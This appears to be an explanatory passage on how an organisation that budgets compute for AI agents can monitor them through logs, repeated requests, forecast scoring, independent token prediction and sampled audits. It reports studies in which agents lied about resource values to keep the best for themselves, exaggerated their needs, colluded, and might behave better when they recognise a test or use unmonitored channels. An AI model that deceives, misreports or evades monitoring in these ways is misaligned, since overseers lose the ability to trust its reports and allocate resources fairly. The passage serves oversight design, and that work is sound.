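A centre can observe an AI agent far more closely than a human team. It can log every token, request and message on its own systems, and often the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, an agent reported the value of different locations to a partner. It had reason to keep the best ones for itself, and 72 of its 128 reports were false. Huang and colleagues could identify every false report because they had the true values. Logs are less useful when nobody knows the truth, when agents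 use a channel the centre doesn't monitor, or when an agent's written reasoning doesn't reflect what drives its choices.

The centre can also repeat a request under different conditions. Zhou and colleagues measured exaggeration by asking the same agent for the same figure with and without something at stake. Unlike a human team, an agent can be restarted with no memory of its first answer. But an agent may recognize a test and behave better than usual, and results for one model may not hold for the next, as with the two Llama models.

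Agents' forecasts are easier to score than human teams' because agents do so many small tasks. Suppose the error in a single forecast is typically as large as the average task. After 400 tasks with independent errors, the centre can estimate an agent's average bias to within about 5% of the average task. For a human team that makes four large requests a year, the uncertainty after a year would be about 50% of the average request. If an agent's forecasts average half of what it uses, the centre can double them, which should work well for a month's budget but not for any one task.

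The centre may not need the agent's own forecast. *TokenCast* (2026) uses a separate program to predict an agent's token use before it starts and to update the prediction as it works, without further calls to a language model. An agent can't inflate the prediction simply by claiming to need more tokens, but it could still do so by wasting them.

Checking only some claims saves money but makes payments more erratic. When Zhou and colleagues simulated audits of 10% of claims, they multiplied the rewards from each audit by ten to keep the average payment the same. This made payments 15 to 30 times as variable as with full audits, so an honest agent with a small balance could run out of credits through bad luck.

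A centre can rewrite an agent's instructions, but that may not remove the need for prices and audits. Huang and colleagues found that warning agents against collusion or unfairness was often not enough while the rules still made such behaviour profitable.
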